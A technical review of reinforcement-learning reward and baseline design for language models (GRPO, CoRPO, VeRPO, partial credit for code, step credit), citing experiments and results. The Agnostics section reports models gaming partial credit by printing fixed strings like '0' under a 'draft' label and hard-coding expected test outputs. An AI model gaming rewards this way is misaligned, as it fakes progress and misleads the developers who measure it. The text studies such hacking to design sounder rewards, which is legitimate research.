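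The sign of a program's advantage also depends on the other programs in the group. The one that passes 40% of the tests gets +0.65 here, but it would get −2.65 if the other seven had each passed 80%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) defends this kind of comparison on the grounds that all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so subtracting their mean cancels out the prompt's difficulty. A fixed baseline doesn't account for the fact that passing 40% of the tests may be a good result on a hard problem but a poor one on an easy problem.

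### What dividing by the standard deviation adds

If one answer scores 0.51 and the other seven score 0.50, the standard deviation is only 0.0033. GRPO gives the best answer +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same weights it would give one success and seven failures. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but adding 0.0001 only lowers the larger weight to +2.57.

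A bonus for correct formatting can have the same effect. If all eight answers are wrong and only one earns the bonus, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the bonus is 0.01 or 0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward gap, not its size.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the distortion can be. In a group of eight answers, some right and some wrong, pass-or-fail rewards have a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it scales up one group's advantages at most 1.51 times as much as another's. The standard deviation of graded rewards has no such lower limit. The paper's models are trained to recommend titles in reply to requests on Reddit, and one version of the reward is the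 share of human responders who named the same title. If 40 people replied, a film that only one of them named can get the same advantage as a film that all 40 named.

One run with this reward diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model, with 2 billion parameters, trained normally with the same reward and a control on answer length, so the paper treats the distortion as a worst case. Dividing by the group's standard deviation even helped on that model.

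*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) emphasises that subtracting the group's mean only rescales the average update, whereas dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. With the division, a problem whose scores are nearly tied counts as much as one whose scores differ widely, so if the small differences are mostly noise, the policy trains on that noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when scores were dense and noisy, and made little difference with pass-or-fail mathematics rewards. For graded scores from a noisy source, leaving out the division is the safer starting point.

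### CoRPO: a baseline with a minimum

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that training should never reinforce a failed answer. Their method, which they published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, replaces GRPO's baseline with

b = max(c, mean of the group's rewards)

where c is the lowest reward that counts as correct. While the group's mean is below c, the baseline is c and every failure has a negative advantage. Once the mean is above c, the method works like GRPO, and correct answers compete with one another.

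They tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge answers rather than solve problems. The model reads a question with one right and one wrong answer, and rates each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward is 1 if it rates the right answer higher by three or four points, and 0.5 if by one or two. If the ratings are equal, or the wrong answer is ahead by one or two points, the reward is −1. Any worse result gets −2. The threshold c is 0.

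In one example, the model preferred the wrong answer and earned −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so the output's advantage was +0.125 under GRPO (before any division by the standard deviation) and −1 under CoRPO. A group of seven −1s and one −2 would have this mean, and GRPO would reinforce seven of the eight failures. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

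The table shows the results for models trained to judge either coding or mathematics answers. Average accuracy is the mean over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Method | Same domain, pass@16 | Same domain, average accuracy | Other domain, pass@16 | Other domain, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GRPO | 87.8 | 67.1 | 88.8 | 60.2 |
| Coding | CoRPO | 87.2 | 65.5 | 90.1 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | GRPO | 89.3 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 47.0 |
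| Mathematics | CoRPO | 88.4 | 61.5 | 83.9 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse in the domain it was trained on and slightly better in the other. The test sets contain 196 coding and 157 mathematics questions, so each difference in pass@16 is one or two questions. Pass@16 is also a weak measure when questions have only two possible answers, since random guessing would nearly always be right at least once in 16 attempts. CoRPO's average accuracy was 1.5 and 0.2 points higher in the other domain and 1.6 and 1.5 points lower in its training domain.

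The threshold clearly changed training. Early on, it set the baseline for about 70% of the outputs, and positive advantages contributed only 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, whereas under GRPO the two contributed about equally. CoRPO also made slower progress on hard questions at first. Midway through training on coding, its pass@16 on hard questions was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, but the two finished within a point of each other.

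### Whether the threshold changes the average update

It seems obvious that reinforcing failures must teach the policy to fail. But as with pass-or-fail rewards, a constant baseline does not change the average update. If each possible answer y has its own logit, the average change in that logit is proportional to

π_y · (r_y − the policy's average reward)

whatever constant is subtracted from the rewards. An answer that scores above the policy's average therefore gains on average, even if it gets a negative advantage every time the policy samples it.

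Suppose the eight programs are the only ones the policy ever writes, each with a probability of 1/8, and that a group contains one of each. With a baseline of 1, the best program's own penalty lowers its logit by 0.175, but the heavier penalties on the other seven raise it by 0.725, so it rises by 0.55 overall. Subtracting the group's mean score instead gives each of the eight programs exactly the same logit change as it gets with a baseline of 1.

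CoRPO's baseline follows the group's mean when that mean is above the threshold, so it is not quite constant. But raising one answer's reward by 1 raises the mean of a group of eight by only 1/8, so the baseline offsets at most an eighth of the increase. Before any division by the standard deviation, the better of two failed answers therefore still gains relative to the worse one on average.

That is the correct behaviour if the score is what we actually want to maximize. If a program that passes 80% of the tests really is more valuable than one that passes 10%, a policy has improved when its programs go from passing 10% to passing 80%.

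### What the threshold can still change

In practice, a group contains only a few of the answers the policy could give. Suppose each of the eight programs has a probability of 1%, and programs outside the group share the remaining 92%. Subtracting the mean raises the best program's logit by 0.55 and leaves the logits of unsampled programs unchanged. A baseline of 1 lowers the best program's logit by 0.14, lowers the other seven by more, and raises the unsampled ones. These differences would average out over many groups from the same policy, but each update changes the policy that produces the next group.

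Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that the choice of baseline can decide where training ends up. They used a problem with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best action less than 1% of the time. They compared two baselines that produce equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, all 15 runs reached the best action, although this can take longer. A low baseline reinforces almost anything the policy tries, so the policy can commit early to the second-best action, while a high baseline keeps it trying alternatives.

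This supports the concern about reinforcing good failures but is not evidence against using the group mean. Using the policy's true average reward, which the group mean estimates, also led to the best action in these experiments. The main results concern the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps on rare actions than the usual training method, so the effect may be weaker in language models.

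A high baseline also adds noise. For the eight programs, the squared advantages add up to 4.92 with a baseline of 1 and to 0.42 with the mean score as the baseline. If the programs' gradients are similar in size, the variance of the update is roughly twelve times as large with the baseline of 1.

Garg and colleagues also argue that a small group's mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. But the mean is too high about as often, which lowers them. On hard problems with pass-or-fail rewards, the bias is in the opposite direction to the one they describe. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of right answers on problems the policy solves less than half the time. At a success rate of 10%, for example, the groups of eight that produce an update have an average mean of 0.18,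 because groups without a right answer produce no update. Raising the baseline further would make this underestimate worse.

All of this assumes that the answers come from the current policy. When they come from an older policy, the baseline does change the average update, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a reason to lower the baseline in that case, namely that an older policy's failures are not particularly worth learning from. Old answers cannot explain the CoRPO results, because those runs made only one update per batch.

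The threshold c needs particular care when the reward is the share of tests passed. If only a program that passes every test counts as correct, c is 1 and the group's mean can never exceed it. A fully correct program then has an advantage of 0, so the method becomes wrong-only training with graded penalties. Lowering c to 0.95 barely helps, because a lone success gets an advantage of only +0.05 while failures get as much as −0.95. The judging task did not have this problem because its threshold of 0 was well below the lowest reward for a correct judgement.

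### When the score is at fault

If reinforcing the best failures makes a policy worse at the real task, the score ranks answers badly. For example, a program that prints "no" for every input could pass 80% of the tests if "no" is the correct output for that many, while an unfinished version of the right algorithm passes only 10%. Subtracting a constant baseline still leaves the first program ranked higher, so the tests or the way their results are converted into a score must change.

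There is some evidence of this problem in code training. Li and colleagues found that when no program in a group passed every test, updates based on pass rates made very little progress towards full correctness.

A reward can reliably separate success from failure but rank the failures unreliably. In the judging task, the reward reliably shows whether the model preferred the right answer, but the designers chose to treat a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one. If that ranking does harm, the simplest remedy is to give every failure the same score. GRPO then never reinforces a failure, and the average update no longer favours one failure over another.

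Random errors in the score can also reverse an answer's sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this happens most often to answers near the group's mean. If a judge adds normally distributed errors to the scores of eight answers, an answer whose true score is one standard deviation of those errors away from the mean gets the wrong sign 14% of the time. At a quarter of that distance, it gets the wrong sign 39% of the time.

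### A fixed baseline for uniform groups

Unlike the group mean, a fixed baseline still gives an update when every answer has the same score. The CoRPO experiments did not test whether this helps, because they discarded such groups. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, did test it, using pass-or-fail rewards and the advantage

A = 2r − 1

A right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1, which is the same as using a baseline of 0.5 and doubling the weights. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was trained for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives test-set accuracy, averaged over five to seven runs. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

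| Answers per group | Group mean, divided by standard deviation | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4 | 73.8 |
| 8 | 81.7 | 85.8 |

In one run with the group mean and groups of four, 69% of the groups gave no update. If the policy had solved every problem 25% of the time, 32% of the groups would have given no update. The actual share was higher because many problems were either very easy or nearly impossible for the model. The run used four groups per step, so on average just over one group per step gave an update.

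Doubling the group size removed most of the difference between the methods. This would be expected if uniform groups were the problem, although the runs with larger groups also had a shorter limit on answer length. The choice of baseline can therefore matter a great deal when training with small groups and small batches, but using larger groups is an alternative to changing the baseline.

Getting some update from every group seems to have mattered more than the average size of the updates. Nie and colleagues also tried a method that gives uniform groups a quarter of the weight they get with the fixed baseline. They calculated that, at a success rate of 25%, this method's average update is smaller than that of the group mean (1.02 compared with 1.43). The method still reached 45.9% with groups of four.

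The 45-point gap in the first row probably overstates how much more mathematics the model learned. The untrained model scored 25.5% in a test that always took the most likely next token, but 81.4% in a second test that sampled answers to 200 of the questions. Nie and colleagues do not explain the difference. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens and the second test allowed 512, so the model may mainly have learned to finish before the cutoff. In the second test, the fixed baseline led the group mean by only 8 points, 93.2% to 85.3%.

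The fixed baseline's advantage also did not reliably extend to harder problems. On MATH-500, it scored 5 points higher than the group mean in one run with groups of four. With groups of eight, it averaged 29.3% over three runs, compared with 32.3% for the group mean, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%, too widely to show reliably which baseline is better. A 2-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that penalties do little for a policy that rarely succeeds.

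The formula A = 2r − 1 can also be used with graded scores, but 0.5 then acts as a pass mark, which needs justification. Of the eight failed programs, the formula would reinforce the one that passes 80% of the tests, with an advantage of +0.6, and penalise the rest.

### Using only the order of the scores

Another approach ignores the size of the scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, introduce Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, which ranks the answers in a group and spaces their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

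A = 2 − 4(rank − 1) / (G − 1)

In a group of eight, the advantages are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The method is meant for reward-model scores, whose order is probably more reliable than the distances between them.

This sets the advantage to zero at the middle rank, so the method reinforces half of every group, however good or bad the answers are. The formula has no rule for ties, which hardly matters with a reward model's finely graded scores but would matter with test pass rates. If tied answers share the average of their ranks, four of the eight failed programs get a positive advantage, compared with two under GRPO. If ties are broken arbitrarily, eight answers with the same score would get different advantages, ranging from +2 to −2.

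Choi and colleagues compared the rank-based method with GRPO on summarising Reddit posts and on chat, using three Qwen3 models and groups of eight. In most comparisons, GPT-5 preferred the rank-based model's answers roughly 50% to 60% of the time. The method also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many training steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates, because its mean squared advantage is 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), or 1.71 for groups of eight, while GRPO's is always 1. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the experiments do not separate the effect of ranking from that of larger updates.

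### Logging how often failures are reinforced

To measure how often a training run reinforces failures, researchers can log three things for each answer: the raw score, the advantage that the update uses (after any threshold, division or filtering) and a separate pass-or-fail label. For a program, the label can be whether it passed every test. If a judge's scores have no obvious pass mark, people need to label a sample of the answers.

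The next step is to count the answers by label and by whether the advantage is positive, negative or zero. The 18% in the CoRPO experiment is the number of failures with a positive advantage as a share of all answers. The share of the total positive advantage that goes to failures is also useful, since a few of them can dominate the update. For the eight failed programs under GRPO, failures with a positive advantage make up 25% of all answers and receive 100% of the positive advantage. Under a pass-or-fail reward both shares should be zero, and any other value indicates a bug or a hidden bonus, such as one for formatting.

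Failures that receive a positive advantage should be counted separately in groups with and without a success. If no answer succeeds and the scores differ, subtracting the mean always gives at least one failure a positive advantage, so a high count may only mean that the problems are hard. In a group with a success, a reinforced failure competes with the success for probability. Suppose one program passes every test, one passes 80% and six pass 10%. The mean score is 0.3, so before any division the success gets an advantage of +0.7 and the best failure gets +0.5.

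A high count of reinforced failures is not enough reason to change the reward, because partial successes may lead to full ones. Researchers can check whether they do by setting aside some of the problems where this happened and testing the policy on them every few hundred steps. If the average score rises but the rate of full success stays flat, the policy is learning to collect partial credit without getting better at solving the problems.

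## Partial credit for programs that pass some tests

If a policy writes 16 programs for a hard programming problem and none passes every test, a pass-or-fail reward gives no update. Rewarding each program for the share of tests it passes can provide one, since those shares usually differ. This helps only if programs that pass more tests are closer to correct, which is often not true on ordinary programming problems. Partial credit has worked better in two narrower roles, as a short warm-up on problems the model never solves and as a supplement to a reward for full success.

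### Pass rates compared with pass or fail

Li and colleagues trained three models with each reward on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, and tested them on 403 newer ones. Every run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. They made one update per batch, so clipping and outdated samples could not affect the comparison. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

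| Model and method | Pass@1, pass or fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass or fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the pass-rate reward took an early lead that had nearly vanished by the end. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which RLOO omits, magnifies partial successes while full ones are scarce.

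In all four comparisons, pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower after pass-rate training than after pass-or-fail training. That is a small difference on 403 problems. For the DeepSeek model under GRPO, 15 test problems were solved only after pass-or-fail training and 8 only after pass-rate training, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The results are therefore better evidence that pass rates don't help than that they do harm. On the training problems, where partial credit should have helped the model solve new ones, the two rewards led to almost the same set of solved problems. There, 45 problems were solved only after pass-rate training and 52 only after pass-or-fail training.

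Two refinements did not reliably help either. One gives harder tests more weight, an idea from *MiMo* (2025), the report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. MiMo's developers sorted each problem's tests into difficulty levels by how often programs from several models passed them. Each level has its own points, much like a subtask in the International Olympiad in Informatics. In the strict version, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and all easier ones. In the soft version, each test passed earns an equal share of its level's points. Suppose five easy tests are worth 0.4 in total and five hard ones 0.6. A program that fails one easy test and passes all the others earns nothing under the strict version and 0.92 under the soft one.

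Li and colleagues used weights modeled on the soft version, and the DeepSeek model finished at 40.4% for pass@1 and 55.3% for pass@16. This is only a rough test of the original because they had to guess at details that MiMo's developers have not published. The other refinement based rewards on pass rates for the first 256 steps, then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. With it, the model finished at 40.6% for pass@1 and 57.8% for pass@16, nearly the same as with pass-or-fail rewards throughout.

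### Why the extra feedback did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that tests for the same problem tend to pass or fail together, which would make pass rates almost all-or-nothing. Among groups whose scores were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

They then checked which way the updates pointed. From an early checkpoint of a pass-rate run, they took 392 problems on which none of the 16 programs passed every test. For each problem, the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 supplied a reference program that did pass. They made one small GRPO update from the 16 failures and measured how it changed the log-probability of the reference:

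Δ = log π_θ′(y* | x) − log π_θ(y* | x)

Here y* is the reference program and θ′ stands for the weights after the update. For a small step, Δ is roughly proportional to

Σ Aᵢ · [∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y* | x)]

The bracket is positive if making program yᵢ more likely also makes the reference more likely. The update therefore helps when the programs with positive advantages are the ones with positive brackets.

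Most values of Δ were close to zero. A pass-or-fail reward would have given exactly zero on these groups, so the pass rates added very little. When Li and colleagues put a correct program into each group, the probability of the reference rose clearly under both rewards. That comparison somewhat favours the correct program, because it was a rewritten copy of the reference. The probe could also miss progress towards a different correct solution, but the near-zero values fit the training results.

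Applying the update for one program at a time showed that, within a single group, some programs raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it. The total was so small because these effects largely cancelled out.

### Dead ends that score well

To find out what kinds of program had opposing effects on training, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference. It sorted the failures into near misses, which a small fix could repair, and dead ends, which used an unsuitable algorithm, relied on a heuristic that happened to suit the tests, or were far too slow. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), GRPO reinforced at least one dead end while penalising at least one near miss. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, 116 (36.5%) had a dead end that passed more tests than any near miss.

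In one of their examples, a program must compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the *other* entries in the original grid, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplies the whole grid together and then divides by each entry. The product becomes so large that the program times out on large grids, but it still passes 84% of the tests. Another program uses a workable method but has a logical error, so it passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward is higher for the first program, even though only the second can be corrected with a small fix.

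This preference can last until the policy carries out the right method correctly most of the time. Suppose the brute-force method always passes 84% of the tests, and the right method passes all of them when the policy makes no mistake and 20% when it does. If the policy carries out the right method correctly with probability q, its average pass rate with that method is q + 0.2(1 − q), which exceeds 0.84 only when q is above 0.8. Below that threshold, changing the baseline would not help, because the brute-force program would still have the higher average score. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the right method earns more on average as soon as q is above zero.

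The 57.4% figure comes from DeepSeek-R1's labels and depends heavily on the choice of labelling model. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of problems with such a conflict was between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the prompt. DeepSeek-R1's figure fell to 21.7% under a stricter definition of a dead end. Hiding each program's pass rate from DeepSeek-R1 lowered its figure to 41.9%, so the scores may have influenced its labels. The share of problems on which the best dead end beat the best near miss was steadier, at 29% to 37% across all versions. Some programs labelled as dead ends may also be sound alternative methods, because every program was judged against one reference. Even the lowest figures would mean that pass rates regularly favour dead ends over near misses.

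### Credit for running without an error

A cruder kind of partial credit rewards a program just for running. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code in less common programming languages such as Lua and Fortran. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning Lua, a program earned 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong output, and 1 if it passed every test.

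The model soon learned to earn the 0.2 without solving the problem. It often said it was giving a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out problems from the competition site Codeforces, the two runs with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a pass-or-fail run. On a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The LiveCodeBench gap is less convincing, because two other pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, and models learned to hard-code the expected outputs.

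*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) goes further in the same direction. Its reward gives 0.2 to a program that parses, 0.4 to one that runs and 0.6 to one that prints anything, and only the last 0.4 depends on the tests. Rewarding output was sensible because about a quarter of the failures they examined printed nothing, sometimes because the program computed a value but never printed it. But a program that always prints "0" also earns 0.6. The trial used 20 prompts per model and had no run with a pass-or-fail reward for comparison, and the best model passed at least one test on only one prompt. These results are too limited to tell whether the reward helped.

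Credit that doesn't depend on correct output may not always be harmful. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards for diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. Rewards from static checks, which examine code without running it, gave more stable training than rewards from running tests. Results were best when the model also received hints about program structure during training. The hints may have kept the model close to real solutions, making it less likely to write empty programs that pass the checks. It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary language models.

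### Making the hard tests count

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, report the best results for partial credit on ordinary problems. They start by observing that on 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of programming problems, more than nine in ten tests were easy, meaning that an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed each one over 80% of the time. A plain pass rate therefore mostly measures success on easy tests.

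Their method, VeRPO, gives each test j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / (number of tests about as hard as test j)

where ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test. The top of the fraction favours hard tests. The bottom, which the method estimates by smoothing over nearby values of ρ, stops a large crowd of similar tests from dominating the score.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

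| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.50 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone does not put B ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests. VeRPO's weights make all the easy tests together worth about 0.15 and all the hard ones about 0.67, however many there are of each. Olympiad subtasks are based on a similar idea.

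Wang and colleagues attribute the problem with pass rates to the baseline, which easy tests inflate. Their second example suggests another explanation. Two programs pass the same 90 easy tests, and one also passes the only hard test. Weighting by difficulty alone gives the weaker program an advantage of −0.88 and the better one −0.21, while VeRPO gives them −0.14 and +0.53. The better program's advantage becomes positive, but its lead is 0.67 under both methods, so on average training favors it over the other by the same amount. The new weights matter because they change which programs score higher, as in the first example, and because they reduce the noise from the easy tests.

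VeRPO also gives a separate reward for passing every test, and adds together the advantages from the two rewards. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. Compared with pass-or-fail GRPO, VeRPO raised average pass@1 across six benchmarks by 3.1 points, and pass@1 on Codeforces by 8.8 points. With one attempt per problem, the average gain was 1.3 points. The table shows how the parts of VeRPO contributed on Codeforces, where pass-or-fail GRPO scored 31.6%.

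| Partial credit | On its own | With a reward for full success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| VeRPO weights | 37.6 | 40.4 |

On its own, the plain pass rate did worse than pass-or-fail GRPO, which agrees with Li and colleagues. The method in the first row gives no partial credit but still scores three points above GRPO. Unlike GRPO, it gives more credit for success in fewer attempts and apparently doesn't divide by the standard deviation. About a third of the 8.8-point gain therefore seems unrelated to partial credit. The rest is still substantial, and VeRPO also beat GRPO by an average of 3.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model.

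The earlier calculation shows why a separate reward for full success helps. If passing every test earns an extra 1, the right method earns a higher average reward than the brute-force one once the policy gets it fully right 36% of the time, rather than 80%. Squaring the pass rate instead lowers this threshold only to 69%. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, train with what they call a squared-incentive reward, but they combine it with a system for revising programs, so their overall gains don't show how much the reward itself contributed.

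### A warm-up for problems the model never solves

Partial credit had its most dramatic success on puzzles that the model initially could not solve at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The factories are described in a newly invented text language, so no model could have seen a solution before. In the main set of puzzles, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular colour sequence.

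A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Sun and colleagues then continued training from a checkpoint of this run, using the pass-or-fail reward. For roughly 450 more steps, under 1% of the programs were correct. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the final model could also solve the test puzzles.

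The warm-up only had to make success possible, and it did not teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps, and training with a pass-or-fail reward can improve the model from there. Continuing to reward programs for the share of tests they passed did not work, perhaps because a factory that rejects every robot already passes every test that expects a rejection.

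A 100-step warm-up also made learning faster and steadier on a related set of puzzles that the model rarely solved, although the evidence is one training curve with the warm-up and one without. The method failed on a harder set, where the pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

Other methods can produce the first few successes. Sun and colleagues also reached near-complete success on the main puzzles by training first on simpler ones about matching colour patterns. Puzzles about comparing numbers, which were as difficult as the colour ones, did not help, so the easier problems have to exercise a related skill. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues added a paragraph of advice about Fortran or OCaml to the prompt, and found that a starting accuracy as low as 0.09% was enough for pass-or-fail training to start making progress. They sampled 128 programs per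 step, so at that rate about one step in nine would contain a success. Adding advice to a prompt takes little effort and, unlike partial credit, gives the policy nothing to exploit.

### When partial credit is worth trying

The value of partial credit depends first on whether the policy ever succeeds. If a reasonable share of groups already contains a correct program, a pass-or-fail reward can reinforce it, and a warm-up adds little. This is probably why the switch after 256 steps made no difference for Li and colleagues, whose models worked on fairly ordinary problems. If the policy never succeeds, partial credit can help, but only if some programs pass some tests. *What Broke & Why* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix bugs in real software projects, where only about 5% of attempts passed any test. After 146 steps, the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. On a task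 like that, most groups would also score 0 if the reward were the share of tests passed.

How long the partial score remains the main reward also matters. The successful experiments either switched to a pass-or-fail reward after a while or used a reward for full success alongside the partial score. When a plain pass rate was the only reward throughout training, it did no better than pass-or-fail in Li and colleagues' comparison and worse in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, and progress stalled on the Manufactoria puzzles.

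Partial credit is safest when a program can earn it only by doing part of the task. Passing a hard test usually requires this, though gaps in the test suite can let wrong programs through. But a program can run without an error or print something without doing any of the task.

### Testing whether a partial score tracks progress

The easiest way to check a partial-credit reward without any training is to score an empty program, a program that prints a constant, and one that hard-codes the examples in the prompt. If any of them scores near the policy's current average, the policy has an easy way to raise its reward without solving anything. This check is especially important for problems with yes-or-no answers.

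A more direct test is to see whether failed programs with higher pass rates are easier to repair. A model gets a fixed number of attempts to fix each of several failed programs with different pass rates. The programs must all be for the same problem, since easy problems tend to have both high pass rates and easy repairs. If programs that pass 80% of the tests are no easier to fix than those that pass 20%, the score is not measuring progress. It also helps to limit how much of the program the model may change, because otherwise it may discard an unworkable approach and write a correct program from scratch.

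Researchers can run Li and colleagues' gradient probe on a saved checkpoint, preferably with several different correct programs for each problem. A poor result is a good reason to drop a partial score, but a good result doesn't guarantee better training. Singh and colleagues found this with a different kind of reward, given for steps within a solution. In their gradient test, it was 1.56 times as efficient per update as rewarding only the final answer, but it did worse once they counted the tokens and computing time it needed.

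The deciding test is a short training run on two copies of the same checkpoint, one rewarded with the partial score and the other with pass or fail. Both copies get the same computing time and are compared on how often their programs pass every test on new problems. It also helps to log partial credit and full success separately in both runs. In the *Agnostics* experiment, a single combined reward curve would have hidden that the partial reward rose clearly faster than the full one while the model was learning to print fixed strings.

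## Credit for intermediate steps

Partial credit can also go to the individual steps of an answer. A single wrong answer can then provide both positive and negative examples, such as a correct setup and the mistake that follows it. But it is hard to tell which steps were good. In the most thorough comparison so far, the computing time this took would have been better used for additional ordinary training.

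### Estimating what a step is worth

The *value* of a partial answer is the probability that the policy will reach a correct final answer from that point. The training software estimates it by sampling several continuations and calculating the fraction that succeed. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it relies on random sampling. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. If 1 of 4 continuations sampled before a step succeeds and 3 of 4 sampled after it succeed, the step earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

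Suppose this step sets up a problem correctly but the answer later goes wrong. The last column of the table adds the step credit to the answer's GRPO advantage, which is −0.58 if two of the eight answers in its group are right.

| Part of the failed answer | Value before | Value after | Step credit | Credit plus GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct setup | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 | −0.08 |
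| Routine algebra | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Arithmetic slip and final answer | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.33 |

Step credit alone reinforces the setup. Adding it to the GRPO advantage only offsets most of the penalty. If all eight answers had failed, the advantage would be 0 and the setup would keep its full +0.5. Whether a good step in a failed answer is reinforced therefore depends on the other answers in the group and on how the two signals are combined.

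Reinforcing steps in a failed attempt doesn't teach the policy to fail, provided the values are accurate. A step can affect the outcome only through what follows it, and the value after the step already averages over everything that could follow. The value before the step is a baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Step credit alone therefore gives the same average update as rewarding correct final answers, and the hope is that it is less noisy.

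Four continuations give a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.5 both before and after a step, the two estimates will differ by 0.5 or more 29% of the time. These errors partly cancel out over a batch, so they have less effect on the update than on the estimate for a single step. Singh and colleagues found that the randomness of the continuations contributed only about 4% of the update's mean squared size, and that most of the noise came from other sources.

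Ordinary GRPO gives a little credit to intermediate steps when several answers in a group begin with the same words. The shared opening receives the combined advantage of all the answers that contain it, so it gains probability if their average reward is higher than the group's. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to a Monte Carlo step reward, and that shared openings are common in practice.

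### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for progress can change which behaviour is best. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle rider who loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, the rider gains 1 point by moving forward and back again, and can repeat this forever. This happened in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated rider rewarded for heading towards its goal rode in circles around the starting point.

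The remedy is to charge for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

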